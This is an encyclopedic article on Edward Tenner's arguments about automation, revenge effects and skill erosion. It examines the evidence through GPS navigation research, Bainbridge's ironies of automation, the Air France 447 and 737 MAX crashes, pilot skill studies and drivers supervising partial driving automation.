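# Edward Tenner on automation, lost skills and misplaced trust in intelligent machines

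## Who Edward Tenner is and how his argument is built

Edward Tenner (born 1944) is an American historian of technology who writes about the unintended consequences of inventions. In his work on automation, he argues that people who rely on automatic systems practise less and watch less closely, so they lack the skill or attention they need when a system fails. People had this worry before he was born, and engineers have stated it more precisely. Tenner made it part of a general account of how technologies disappoint their users, and later applied it to algorithms.

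According to Edward Tenner's website, he earned a doctorate in German history at the University of Chicago in 1972 and then became science editor at Princeton University Press, where his authors included the physicist Richard Feynman. The reference entry *Tenner, Edward* dates the Princeton job from 1975 to 1991. Since then he has been an independent writer, with visiting posts at universities and at the Smithsonian Institution. *Why Things Bite Back* (1996) made him well known. *Our Own Devices* (2003) is about how everyday objects such as chairs and helmets affect the people who use them, *The Efficiency Paradox* (2018) is about algorithms, and *Why the Hindenburg Had a Smoking Lounge* (2025) collects his essays.

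Tenner works from cases. In *Why Things Bite Back*, a 1997 interview in Invention & Technology, he described filing cabinets of clippings going back to the 1980s. He said that much social science starts with a theory and looks for evidence, whereas he had been drawn to "things that still had no name, let alone a theory". Before he had a name for what linked such cases, he kept a file of reports about drivers who bought cars with antilock brakes and then used the brakes as a reason to drive faster.

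### Revenge effects and chronic problems

Tenner uses the term "revenge effect" for an unintended result of a technology that undoes its benefit or creates a new problem. Office paper was one of his first examples. Forecasters expected networked personal computers to create the paperless office, but offices used more paper than before. Tenner told Invention & Technology that computers encouraged people to write long documents but were a poor way to read them. Faster laser printers made it easy to print the documents instead, and staff who did not trust backup tapes also kept paper copies.

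Tenner's example of a revenge effect, quoted in Merrill's (1999) *Why Things Bite Back*, a review of the book, is a cancer drug that causes a second, equally lethal cancer. A cancer drug that causes baldness has a side effect. Merrill takes "revenge effect" to cover results that cancel part of the benefit. Tenner was stricter in PSNet's *In Conversation with… Edward Tenner, PhD* (2011), an interview for a patient-safety site, where he reserved the term for a result that cancels the whole reason for doing something. If autopilots weaken pilots' skills somewhat but still make flying safer overall, the lost skill is a revenge effect only in Merrill's looser sense.

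The larger thesis of the 1996 book is that technology tends to replace acute dangers, which are clearly defined and come to an end, with chronic problems that need continuing work. The London Review of Books' *Why Things Bite Back* gives an example. In the late 1970s, fast medical evacuation, learned in Vietnam, sharply cut the number of Americans who died of head injuries before reaching a hospital. Many more people with severe brain damage then needed daily care.

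Automatic devices also create work for people. Merrill quotes Tenner's figures for burglar alarms in Philadelphia in the early 1990s. Of 157,000 automatic calls over three years, 3,000 were real, and the rest took up the equivalent of 58 full-time police officers. In *The Gremlin in the Machine*, Lears reports Tenner's warning that so-called automated medical treatment "requires greater attention" from doctors, nurses, technicians and programmers, because unmonitored software can miss a dangerous condition or give the wrong dose. The computer scientist John McCarthy, reviewing the book in Times Higher Education's *Silent revenge of the gypsy moth* (1996), summarized its main recommendation as eternal vigilance.

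The 1996 book also contains an early version of the argument about skill. Lears retells the story of a Stanford student who went through four weeks of tests for stomach pain before doctors at the hospital identified a ruptured appendix. A retired physician, a friend of the family, had recognised the symptoms at once, but the young doctors trusted the tests. One story cannot establish that doctors in general had become worse at diagnosis. Tenner also did not yet have a category for lost skill among his five kinds of revenge effect (rearranging, repeating, recomplicating, regenerating and recongesting).

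By 2011 Tenner had become more cautious about claiming that automation weakens vigilance. In the PSNet interview, the physician Robert Wachter asked him whether cockpit automation lulls pilots into not paying attention. Tenner replied that the risk had always been there. Opponents of railway signals had argued in the 19th century that engine drivers would watch the red and green lights and neglect their senses, and he noted that people had made such arguments against systems whose benefits everyone now takes for granted. He did not think that automation necessarily leads people to abandon their skills, "although the tendency is clearly there". He thought the outcome depended on "constant training and practice" in working with little or no support, which made it in his view a problem of organisations more than of machines. It is also a problem of money, since somebody has to pay for people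 to practise skills they rarely use.

### The efficiency paradox

*The Efficiency Paradox* narrows Tenner's subject from technology in general to algorithms and the online platforms built on them. *Edward Tenner ’65 Questions How Efficient We Really Are* (Laubach, 2018) reprints the book's opening pages, in which Tenner admits that in 1996 he had hardly thought of efficiency as a threat. He changed his mind because, after about 2005, people stopped putting their smartphones away, and Google, Facebook and Amazon came between users and the open web.

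Tenner defines efficiency as producing goods, services, information or transactions with a minimum of waste. According to the Washington Examiner's *Efficiency Is a Choice*, he applies the word to any technology meant to reduce the human time a task takes, and he distinguishes it from effectiveness. A motor plow is more effective than a horse because it does far more work, but it uses about 13 times the energy. His argument about skill depends on the point about human time, because people practice a skill while doing a task and lose that practice when a device saves them the time.

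The efficiency paradox is Tenner's claim that seeking maximum efficiency at all times helps in the short run but lowers efficiency in the long run. In a 2018 interview with Knowledge at Wharton, he gave the example of electronic medical records. They were meant to end the costly misreading of doctors' handwriting, but they shifted standardised data entry onto doctors, many of whom now complain of burnout. He allowed that the problem might be how hospitals had introduced the records.

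The book opens with seven drawbacks of efficiency, which Ramapo College's *Effective Learning is Inefficient* summarises:

- Searches return what the user was looking for and leave no room for chance discoveries.
- Narrow focus hides larger patterns.
- Small disturbances set off cascades, as in a market crash.
- Skills erode.
- Numerical targets distort behaviour, as when teachers teach to the test.
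- Data pile up faster than anyone can make sense of them.
- A successful algorithm spreads until the system that relies on it can no longer adapt.

Skill erosion, or deskilling, means losing an ability, or failing to acquire it, because a machine does the task. It is one of seven items, and much of the book is about the other six.

Tenner's remedies involve three more terms, which he explained to Knowledge at Wharton. Desirable difficulty is effort that slows a learner down but improves understanding or memory. For example, a student who takes notes in longhand cannot record a lecture word for word, and so has to digest and paraphrase it. Tacit knowledge is what people know and use but cannot fully put into words. Redundancy means having independent backup systems so that one fault does not become a disaster. Tenner's model is the advanced aircraft, whose designers give crucial functions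 to several computers that have different hardware and run software written by different programmers. Unlike the other two, redundancy does not depend on the operator's memory or alertness.

### The chain of reasoning and its engineering source

Tenner's remarks on automation join into a chain:

1. A system gives reliable help.
2. Because the help is reliable, people practise the task less and pay less attention to how the system is doing it.
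3. On a rare occasion the system fails.
4. The person who ought to catch the failure cannot.

The chain is a reconstruction from books and interviews years apart; Tenner's own presentation is looser and relies on examples. Its second step combines practice and attention, which are different things. A pilot may be able to fly but not be watching the instruments, or may be watching them closely but no longer know what to do.

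Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described an engineering version of the chain more than a decade before *Why Things Bite Back*. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) covers chemical plants, power stations and other process industries, with some examples from the flight deck. It begins with designers who regard the human operator as unreliable and try to remove him. They automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the operator the remaining tasks of monitoring the machine and stepping in when it goes wrong. Bainbridge argues that automation undermines the operator's preparation for the takeover, the moment when an automatic system hands control back to a person.

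According to the paper, an experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and the process swings around its target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the fine sense of timing, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may take over as a novice. Knowledge also becomes harder to retrieve when people don't use it often. Operators who ran plants by hand used to arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator who must act at once on an alarm has had no such time. Takeovers also tend to come when something unusual is wrong, which calls for more skill than normal running does. Bainbridge added that the first people to supervise an automated plant had once run it manually, but their successors would have no such skill to draw on. Tenner's definition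 of skill erosion also covers this loss between generations.

Bainbridge relied on laboratory studies of vigilance from around 1950, which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to detect rare faults, and somebody then has to notice when the alarm is broken. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the largest investment in training. The proposed remedies include a short period of manual control in every shift or, if that isn't possible, practice on a simulator.

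All this is a problem for vigilance as a remedy. Tenner means more by vigilance than watching a dial. According to Merrill, he expected it to arise because a growing revenge effect gives people a reason to change their behaviour, which keeps the effect in check. That is plausible for problems people notice, such as traffic jams or resistant bacteria, but a system that fails once in ten years gives people no such reason between failures. Training, which Tenner proposed in 2011, is closer to Bainbridge's own remedy, though it more obviously restores skill than attention.

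*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) restates the irony from Bainbridge's short paper for AI agents, software that carries out tasks with little supervision. The best-known popular version is Nicholas Carr's *The Glass Cage* (2014). According to *The Tools of Their Tools* in The New Atlantis, Carr's book warns of a loss of agency and meaningful work as well as the danger of accidents. Tenner calls Carr a pessimist and says that "technological optimism is, on balance, a blessing", but the Washington Examiner's reviewer thought Tenner's book was closer in tone to Carr's than Tenner wanted to admit.

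Carr's book also popularised two terms from human-factors research, the study of how people and machines work together. Automation complacency is the drop in attention when people supervise a system that usually works. Automation bias, or overtrust, is accepting a machine's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong. For example, a complacent navigator does not look out of the window, while an overtrusting one sees a coast where the screen shows open sea and still believes the screen.

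### Objections to the method

Tenner collected cases in which technology disappointed people, but such a collection cannot show how common they are. McCarthy raised this objection in Times Higher Education, noting that airbags had by then saved 1,500 lives in the United States and killed 22 infants. He regretted that Tenner had not made more comparisons of that kind. Kirkus Reviews complained that *Why Things Bite Back* inflated useful observations into universal truths. Reviewers responded similarly to the 2018 book. The Washington Examiner praised its range of knowledge but had trouble finding a clear argument in it. A review reprinted by the Iowa City Public Library called it an "eclectic bunch of anecdotes and studies", though it credited Tenner with a new frame.

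Eugene Rosa, a professor of environmental policy, made a related criticism in a letter to the editor in Invention & Technology, *When Readers Bite Back* (1997). Rosa argued that people are as bad at predicting good surprises as bad ones, so an explanation of unexpected consequences has to cover both, and Tenner's covered mostly harm. Tenner agreed that he had emphasized harm, and said he had needed to keep the book to a manageable length. He was gathering counterexamples for a sequel, including magnetic recording tape, which grew out of the methods that makers of gold-tipped cigarettes in Weimar Germany used to bind gold to paper. But he also defended treating the two kinds of surprise differently, writing that happy surprises come from people responding creatively to the unexpected, while revenge effects come from a failure to imagine how technical, biological and social systems will interact.

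The record does not support calling Tenner a technophobe. He was an early user of email and word processing, and he told PSNet that he rejects the strong precautionary principle, which forbids trying anything new until it is known to be harmless. He has also rejected arguments that would have helped his case. Some risk analysts hold that seat belts and antilock brakes are futile because drivers respond by taking more risks. In the introduction to his 2025 collection, excerpted in Harvard Magazine's *Essays from Edward Tenner* (2025), he calls such claims mistaken as general long-term rules, though they may hold while a device is new. This is a fair-minded concession about the cases that started his files, but it does not provide the counts McCarthy asked for.

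The London Review of Books made a deeper objection, that Tenner has no general mechanism. Insects become resistant to a pesticide because natural selection favors the survivors, but nothing selects for telephone systems that break down, so it is unclear that the two belong under one name. His argument about automation is less exposed to this objection than the rest of his work because it names a mechanism, the decline of practice and attention, and researchers can measure both in people who use a machine and people who do not. McCarthy's objection still applies in full, because counting the failures that people missed means little without also counting the errors that the machine prevented.

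## Satellite navigation and the loss of unused skills

Finding one's way is a good test of that mechanism, because many people stopped practising the skill at about the same time. The Global Positioning System (GPS) is a network of American military satellites that lets a receiver calculate its position. In *Let's get lost*, an excerpt from *The Efficiency Paradox*, Tenner traces the change to the US government's release of accurate signals to the public in May 2000 and the spread of smartphones a few years later. He doesn't dispute the benefits, but he asks what people may be losing as travel becomes more efficient.

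### What turn-by-turn directions take over

The excerpt begins with the orators of Greece and Rome, who memorised speeches by placing each point in a room of an imagined house. Tenner reasons that if minds grasp knowledge spatially, a device that does people's spatial thinking for them may affect more than how they travel. He reports that a growing number of geographers, neuroscientists and psychologists have misgivings about such devices, and he leaves it to them to explain how the effect would work.

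Drivers without directions must work out where they are, choose a route, and check at each junction that the street ahead is the one they expected. According to *Using spontaneous eye blink-related brain activity to investigate cognitive load*, phone maps now locate people, plan their route and show them where to turn, and people who keep their eyes on the map pay less attention to their surroundings.

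Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, distinguish two ways of learning a route. One is to learn where landmarks lie in relation to one another, which builds a mental map and depends on the hippocampus, a brain region also involved in remembering events. The other is to learn a list of responses, such as turning left at the next corner, which depends on a region involved in habits. A list is enough for a familiar journey, but someone who knows only the turns cannot work out a detour when a bridge is closed. Spoken directions resemble such a list, except that the driver doesn't have to remember them.

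Planning a route seems to help people remember a place. In an experiment described in *Relationships between Methods for Presenting Information on Navigation Tools*, people whose tool displayed a route simply followed it, and were worse at recognising scenes afterwards than people with a paper map that showed no route. In Tenner's terms, choosing the route was a desirable difficulty.

### Waylosing, local knowledge and Waze

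Tenner thinks travellers also lose useful accidents. "Waylosing" is his word for "productive and instructive disorientation", the wrong turns and dead ends that lead people to things no guidebook lists. His example comes from Heidelberg, where he was an exchange student in the late 1960s. He took a pair of shoes to be repaired and found an elderly cobbler up a flight of stairs in a back alley. The visit later made the 19th-century artisans in his dissertation much more vivid to him. This is a poor example of waylosing, since he was on an errand and a phone would have led him up the same alley. He adds that most people seem able to recall a productive incident of getting lost, but they have less reason to remember the times it only made them late.

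Local knowledge is what people learn about a place by travelling through it. In an April 2018 interview in The Verge, *Why trying to be too efficient will make us less efficient*, Tenner describes an intersection on the shortest route. He knows from experience that traffic backs up there and that a longer route is quicker.

Tenner applies these ideas to Waze, Google's navigation app. He told Knowledge at Wharton that he started as a critic and came to use it more and more, but that it occasionally makes a "terrific blunder". He advises using the app while staying aware of where one is. He told The Verge that when a direction looks wrong, he tries to pull over and check a printed map to find out what has happened.

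That is a sensible habit, but it depends on noticing when a direction looks wrong. A driver near home can do this, but in an unfamiliar city, where directions are most useful, the driver has little to compare them with. Tenner also learned to find his way decades before Waze existed, so his success with it is weak evidence about people who have never navigated without it.

### The Naval Academy and the sextant

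Tenner concludes that GPS can be "skill enhancing, not deskilling", but only if people keep the ability to navigate without it. He sees old and new technologies as layers that add to one another, and complains that Silicon Valley and some of its critics both assume people must choose between them. His model is the United States military, which has returned to celestial navigation, in which a navigator fixes a ship's position by measuring the angles of the sun and stars with a sextant.

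Tenner writes that the US Naval Academy dropped celestial navigation in 1998 and restored it in 2010. The second date is wrong. According to Military Times' *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation* (2015), the academy cut the full course in 1998 and ended the remaining lessons within years. Its 2010 curriculum manual did not mention the subject, and lessons returned in 2015. *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015), the Navy's own account, dates the removal to 2006 and the return to the summer of 2015. The two accounts are consistent if the last lessons stopped in 2006. The event closest to Tenner's date is the Navy's 2011 decision to resume celestial navigation training for ships' navigators.

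The restored training was also modest. Third-year midshipmen got three hours of theory within a broader navigation course, taught with slides, homework and tests. A spokeswoman told Ocean Navigator that they "do not learn to use the sextant". The Navy's Surface Warfare School gave officers 26 hours, with sextant practice. The academy's decision supports Tenner's claim that the Navy wanted a backup to GPS, but most graduates of the three-hour course could not have provided that backup.

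Lieutenant Commander Ryan Rogers, who taught navigation at the academy, told Military Times that the Navy had gone about ten years without teaching celestial navigation, so new lieutenants had never learned it. A private foundation set up in the early 1980s to preserve the skill had disbanded in 2002 because its old navigators had died. Bainbridge described the same problem, on a smaller scale, in the second generation of operators. The academy recovered partly because the US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching the subject and shared its materials.

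### What the studies measured

Tenner's book came out before most of the relevant research. To show skill erosion, researchers would need to show that using GPS makes people worse at navigating without it, but much of the evidence concerns a slightly different question.

The best-known early experiment, by Toru Ishikawa and colleagues, tested people while they were using GPS. Jarrett (2008), in *Don’t ditch your paper maps just yet*, reports that 66 people walked six short urban routes with three turns each. 22 used a phone with GPS and 23 used a paper map, while a researcher led the other 21 along each route before they walked it alone. The GPS group walked further and more slowly than the map users and stopped more often. They also drew poorer sketches of the routes afterwards, and were worse at pointing back to the start than the people who had been shown the way. Ishikawa's team suggested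 that the walkers were unused to the technology, that the small screen could not always show both position and destination, and that people stared at it instead of looking around. The first two explanations may have more to do with phones in 2008 than with GPS. A few short walks also cannot show whether anyone had become a worse navigator.

To look for lasting effects of GPS use, Dahmani and Bohbot interviewed 50 regular drivers in Montreal, aged 19 to 35, to estimate their lifetime hours of use, and tested them without GPS in two virtual mazes surrounded by landmarks. In one maze, participants learned which path in each pair led to an object, and then saw the same paths in new pairs. Those who had learned that the path lay a bit to the right of the pyramids could still find the object, but those who had learned to go left on seeing the pyramids made mistakes.

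Dahmani and Bohbot found that drivers with more GPS experience did slightly worse on the first test with new pairs (a correlation of −0.22, where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one). They also drew poorer maps of the other maze (−0.22) and noticed fewer landmarks (−0.26), but they did not take longer to learn either maze. Correlations of this size account for roughly 5 to 7 per cent of the differences between people.

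Three years later, 13 of the 50 came back. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime showed a steeper decline in map drawing (−0.52) and in the second test with new pairs (−0.68), after adjustment for their earlier scores and earlier GPS use. Dahmani and Bohbot infer that GPS caused the decline. They argue that if people had turned to GPS because their navigation was failing, heavier users should have had a lower opinion of their own sense of direction, and they didn't. This inference is shaky, because people's opinions of their sense of direction were a poor guide to how they performed. Those opinions were unrelated to scores in one maze, and in the other the more confident people made more errors on the second test. With only 13 people and 22 correlations, of which seven were significant, the results could also be due to chance. Dahmani and Bohbot caution against strong conclusions.

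The opposite explanation is that people with a poor sense of direction choose to use GPS more. In *How is GPS used?*, Topete, He and colleagues (2024) point out that both may be true, since people who doubt their ability may rely on the device, practise less and get worse. They also cite Ishikawa's 2019 finding that people who had used in-car navigation for more years found their way less efficiently, whatever their self-rated sense of direction or spatial aptitude. This is better evidence that using the devices erodes the skill, though the navigation test had only three trials.

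Miola, Muffato and colleagues, in *GPS use and navigation ability*, a 2024 review, gathered 23 studies and pooled the results of 18. They separated three outcomes that earlier writers had often run together:

| Outcome | Pooled correlation with GPS use (95% interval) | Experiments comparing GPS with other aids or none |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the surroundings | −0.18 (−0.28 to −0.08) | 2 better with GPS, 2 worse, 2 no different |
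| Finding the way | 0.07 (−0.28 to 0.41) | 6 better with GPS, 2 worse, 1 no different |
| Self-rated sense of direction | −0.25 (−0.39 to −0.12) | None |

In eight of the nine wayfinding experiments in the middle row, people used the device during the test, so the results show that GPS helps people who have it but not what happens when it is taken away. The ninth, a 2018 experiment by Fajnerová and colleagues, came closest to testing skill erosion directly. It tested people's wayfinding before and after three months of GPS use and found no difference from a group without aids. Miola and colleagues rated it at high risk of bias, so it is also limited evidence on whether GPS use erodes skill.

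Age may matter as well. In *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers* (2025), healthy older people who relied more on GPS rated their sense of direction lower but did no worse on objective navigation tests. One suggested reason is that they had learned to navigate before GPS became common. If so, GPS would have a larger effect on people who never learn to navigate without it, and a study of experienced drivers would miss that effect.

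Some evidence also supports "skill enhancing." In *Development of a self-report measure of GPS uses*, Miola, Muffato and colleagues (2024) found that people who used GPS to orient themselves scored higher on a map task, although they also reported more dependence on it. The higher scores may simply reflect that people who like maps use GPS that way. Tenner's argument depends as much on attention as on practice, and a more direct test of attention is under way. *Is GPS reliance making troops less observant?* (Seck, 2026) describes a yearlong study that uses virtual reality to compare observation and recall in people with and without navigation aids.

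### Whether the skill is worth keeping

Even if GPS erodes navigation skills, it may be sensible to let them go. The full title of USC Dornsife's *Yes, GPS apps make you worse at navigating* continues "but that's OK". Psychologists call handing a mental task to a tool cognitive offloading, and people do it whenever they write a shopping list.

The Navy's figures support this case. A skilled celestial navigator may get within a mile and a half of the true position, while GPS is accurate to within feet, and as of 2015 the government had never shut the system off. Rogers studied the stars for two weeks in 2004 before navigating aboard a cruiser, and never needed a sextant. Practice also takes time that people could use for something else. When the academy dropped its course in 1998, it added lessons in computer navigation.

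Offloading can free attention as well. One experiment reviewed by Miola and colleagues found that people in a driving simulation made fewer errors with GPS than with printed directions. People also offload selectively. Topete and colleagues report that they vary their use of GPS with how well they know a place, and most often use functions such as time and traffic estimates. Traffic estimates can reflect a recent crash, which a driver could not know about from memory.

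Tenner replies that rare failures matter because a system open to natural hazards or attack, with no human backup, can hardly count as efficient in the long run. Arneson lists mundane causes of failure, such as electrical faults and satellite malfunctions, as well as cyberattack. Michigan Public (2016) reports that investigators partly blamed problems with electronic navigation for at least one grounding of a Navy ship in the preceding decade.

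The reply is strongest where a failure can kill and help is far away. Claudio Aporta and Eric Higgs (2005) studied the arrival of GPS among Inuit hunters in Igloolik, in the Canadian Arctic. According to Popular Science's *GPS gives directions, but what does it take away?*, the residents who knew most about traditional wayfinding were in their seventies and eighties. They had learned to read wind, snow, stars and currents, and had memorised hundreds of place names. A receiver gave hunters an answer that, in Aporta and Higgs's words, "required no involvement of the traveler with the environment". McGill University's *Satellite Culture (Indigenous GIS)* notes that Aporta and Higgs drew on the philosopher Albert Borgmann's theory of how modern devices come between people and the world. Dahmani and Bohbot, citing the same study, observe that the most direct route there is rarely the best, that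 GPS does not account for whether a route is safe, and that heavy reliance on it can be fatal if the receiver breaks down. However, Aporta and Higgs's case study gives no count of hunters lost through GPS to compare with those it helped get home.

An outage usually makes a city driver late. Even at sea, a ship can manage with a few people who can use a sextant. The Navy began in roughly this way, by retraining its navigators first. Outages are therefore a better reason to pay to keep some experts in practice than to ask every driver to do without directions.

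Unlike a screen that goes dark, Waze's blunders give the driver a plausible but wrong route. An expert elsewhere is no help if nobody knows to ask, so the driver has to notice the error, which requires some knowledge of the surroundings. Such knowledge is one of two things that Miola and colleagues found to be lower among people who use GPS more.

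## Autopilots, driver assistance and the person who must take over

Airlines train and pay pilots to notice when an automatic system goes wrong, so aviation is where Tenner's remedy of constant practice ought to work best. In an April 2019 KJZZ radio interview, *Does Modern Technology Actually Make Our Lives More Efficient?*, he said there was "no doubt that autopilot generally makes things safer", provided the system has redundancy and the crew is trained for the unusual case that may come up once in a thousand times or less. He called people and machines complementary, and rejected both a return to the old way and complete automation.

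Tenner argued for redundancy in 2018, telling Knowledge at Wharton that several independently programmed computers are unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time. But according to *Too Much Information*, The American Scholar's review of *The Efficiency Paradox*, the book's examples include pilots whose dependence on computerised programs leads to sometimes fatal "skill erosion", a problem that ordinary drivers would soon share.

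Flying by hand may restore a pilot's lost skill but do little for inattention, so the remedy depends on which problem caused the crash.

### Air France 447

The best-known failed takeover happened over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009. The BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, reconstructed it from the flight recorders in its final report of July 2012. An Airbus A330 was carrying 228 people from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. At about two in the morning the captain went to rest and left two co-pilots in the cockpit. The one at the controls was 32 and had 2,936 flying hours; his colleague was 37 and had 6,547. The aircraft was cruising on autopilot at 35,000 feet, near storm clouds.

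1. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected. Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the computers had detected that the readings disagreed. The flight controls also switched to a mode without their usual protection against a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift.
2. The pilot took the controls and pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed and lost speed. His colleague called out that they had lost the speed readings, and asked him several times to descend. He lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb.
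3. After 46 seconds the stall warning began to sound continuously. Recovery from a stall requires lowering the nose, but the pilot selected full thrust and raised it.
4. About a minute after the disconnection, all the airspeed displays were correct again. The aircraft peaked at about 38,000 feet and began to fall.
5. The captain came back after about a minute and a half. By then the aircraft was dropping at 10,000 feet a minute. The stall warning had sounded for 54 seconds and then stopped, because the computers rejected the readings that triggered it once the measured speed was very low.
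6. When the pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning came back. At least twice he reacted by pulling up, which silenced it.
7. The recordings end at 2:14:28, less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection. Everyone aboard died.

The aircraft's redundancy failed first, because the same ice affected all three of its sources of airspeed information. Tenner's argument that independent systems seldom fail together holds for faults in their programming, but not when the systems all depend on probes that freeze in the same cloud.

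In the minutes before the disconnection, the co-pilots discussed the turbulence, warned the cabin crew, turned 12 degrees to the left and slowed down. The pilot responded to the disconnection at once. Inattention is therefore a poor explanation for what followed. His colleague then monitored the flight path poorly, and neither man identified the stall, but the BEA attributes much of the confusion to surprise.

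Lack of skill explains more. Both co-pilots had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed within the previous year, but neither had trained for it, or for flying by hand, at high altitude, where the controls need a lighter touch. The younger co-pilot had flown 368 hours in six months but made only 16 landings. An internal Air France review had found that some long-haul pilots had poor piloting abilities. The BEA doubted that airline training in general built or maintained the skills needed to recognise a stall. If so, the co-pilots may never have learned those skills, rather than losing them through dependence on the autopilot. More hand-flying on ordinary flights would not have filled that gap in their training.

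The cockpit's design also contributed. It displayed no clear message that the airspeeds disagreed, and its stall warning was misleading because it stopped when the stall got worse. Crews on earlier flights had also failed to apply the unreliable-airspeed procedure, but they had stayed close to their flight path. The airline, the manufacturer and the regulators concluded from this that the risk was under control.

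### The Boeing 737 MAX

In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, an automatic system put the aircraft in danger. Boeing had given the 737 larger, more fuel-efficient engines, which changed how it handled, and had added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated the nose was too high. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the sensor gave false readings, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the crews could not recover. The crashes killed 346 people. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual before the first crash, so the Lion Air crew could not have practised for it.

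Regulators had grounded the 737 MAX about a month before Tenner's KJZZ interview. He named no aircraft, but he was probably thinking of it when he said that manufacturers seeking fuel economy and ease of operation had overlooked rare circumstances. He concluded that pilots need the skill and training to respond. They do, but his other condition matters more here. MCAS acted on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft carried two. Comparing the two, as Boeing's redesign does, would have exposed the false reading.

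### Which flying skills fade

Crashes are too rare and complex to show how automation affects pilots in general. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft. All had once trained thoroughly in flying on basic instruments, but only two still practised, even occasionally, with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows which control movements to make) switched off.

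The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact. During arrival at an unfamiliar airport, they strayed off course in one of 48 assignments without either aid, compared with none with the autopilot. Altitude errors rose from one in 48 to five in 48, but the differences in this phase were not statistically significant.

The pilots were much weaker at the thinking that goes with hand-flying. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, only one of the 16 completed an arrival, an approach and an abandoned landing without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and three descended below the minimum height. A 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch and colleagues had found the same difference between physical and mental skills in pilots who stopped flying for four months. These pilots needed to practise their mental skills more often than their physical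 ones, whereas Bainbridge had stressed the loss of physical skill in process operators.

Casner and colleagues also switched off the alerts that identify faults and made every airspeed display give a false reading, much as happened on Air France 447. Fifteen of the 16 pilots followed the false speed until the stall warning went off. Fourteen then lowered the nose, which was the correct response and the opposite of what the Air France pilot did. Half of them had the problem under control after no more than two warnings, while the rest set off between four and 13.

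About every two minutes, the researchers asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Unrelated thoughts took up 20 per cent of the time on autopilot and 7 per cent when the pilots flew by hand without the flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who follow what the computer is doing practise the reasoning even when they touch nothing, so inattention would itself cause loss of skill. That is plausible, but the study had only 16 pilots, and weaker pilots may simply daydream more. The study identified which skills were weak, but it could not measure how far automation had weakened them because it had no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation.

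Pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's refresher courses handled the failures no better than those who did not, which is awkward for Tenner. Casner and colleagues think such courses may cover only a few familiar faults. If that is right, training for the once-in-a-thousand case has to teach pilots to diagnose unfamiliar faults, which is harder than drilling them in a known procedure. "Use it or lose it" was Casner's advice in an interview with Inside Science.

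### What a human check is worth

How much these weaknesses matter depends on how often the machine fails. In a simple model, the rate of harm equals the machine's error rate multiplied by the share of errors that the person misses. The numbers here are invented:

| Machine's error rate | Share of errors the person catches | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 uses | 90% | 1 in 10,000 uses |
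| 1 in 1,000 uses | 50% | 1 in 2,000 uses |
| 1 in 10,000 uses | No human check | 1 in 10,000 uses |

When the person supervising a machine catches 50 per cent of its errors instead of 90, five times as many get through, even though the machine makes no more errors than before. An unsupervised machine that made a tenth as many errors would do as well as the original machine with a supervisor who catches 90 per cent.

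In this model, making a machine more reliable could also let more errors through if its supervisor becomes less attentive. Suppose engineers make the original machine three times as reliable, and its supervisor relaxes and catches only half the errors. One error in 6,000 uses then gets through, which is worse than the original 1 in 10,000. That would be a revenge effect even in Tenner's strict sense. But if the machine becomes more than ten times as reliable, fewer errors get through than at the start even if the supervisor misses all of them, because the supervisor was already missing a tenth.

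The model simplifies real takeovers by leaving out the harm people do when they intervene. On Air France 447, the crew's response turned a fault that lasted about a minute into a crash. The model also leaves out the mistakes people make without a machine, which were Tenner's point of comparison when he said that autopilot makes flying safer.

### Drivers who supervise

Car owners now do a similar job with almost no training. SAE International, a standards body, classifies driving automation by level. A Level 2 system, or partial automation, steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. A Level 4 system does all the driving without supervision, but only within set conditions, such as a mapped part of a city.

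The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent people cars with partial automation for a month. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that 29 people in Volvos ate, groomed themselves and used electronic devices more with the system on than off. In a separate study, 14 people drove about 12,000 miles with Tesla's Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 warnings to pay attention. Between the first week and the fourth, drivers got 26 per cent more first reminders per mile, but the rate at which these escalated to stronger warnings fell by 64 per cent. The drivers had learned how long they could ignore the road and when to nudge the wheel. About half the warnings were unfair because the driver had a hand on the wheel but was not moving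 it enough for the sensor to detect.

Two crashes in 2024 show how such habits can end. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes them in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026). Both involved a Ford using BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved highways. In San Antonio, a driver who kept looking at his car's touchscreen hit a stationary Honda at about 75 miles per hour and killed its driver. A camera was tracking his gaze, but each brief glance at the road reset its timer. In Philadelphia, an impaired driver who was probably using her phone hit two stopped cars at 72 miles per hour in a 45-mile-per-hour zone, killing both drivers. In each case, a driver just ahead had swerved around the obstacle.

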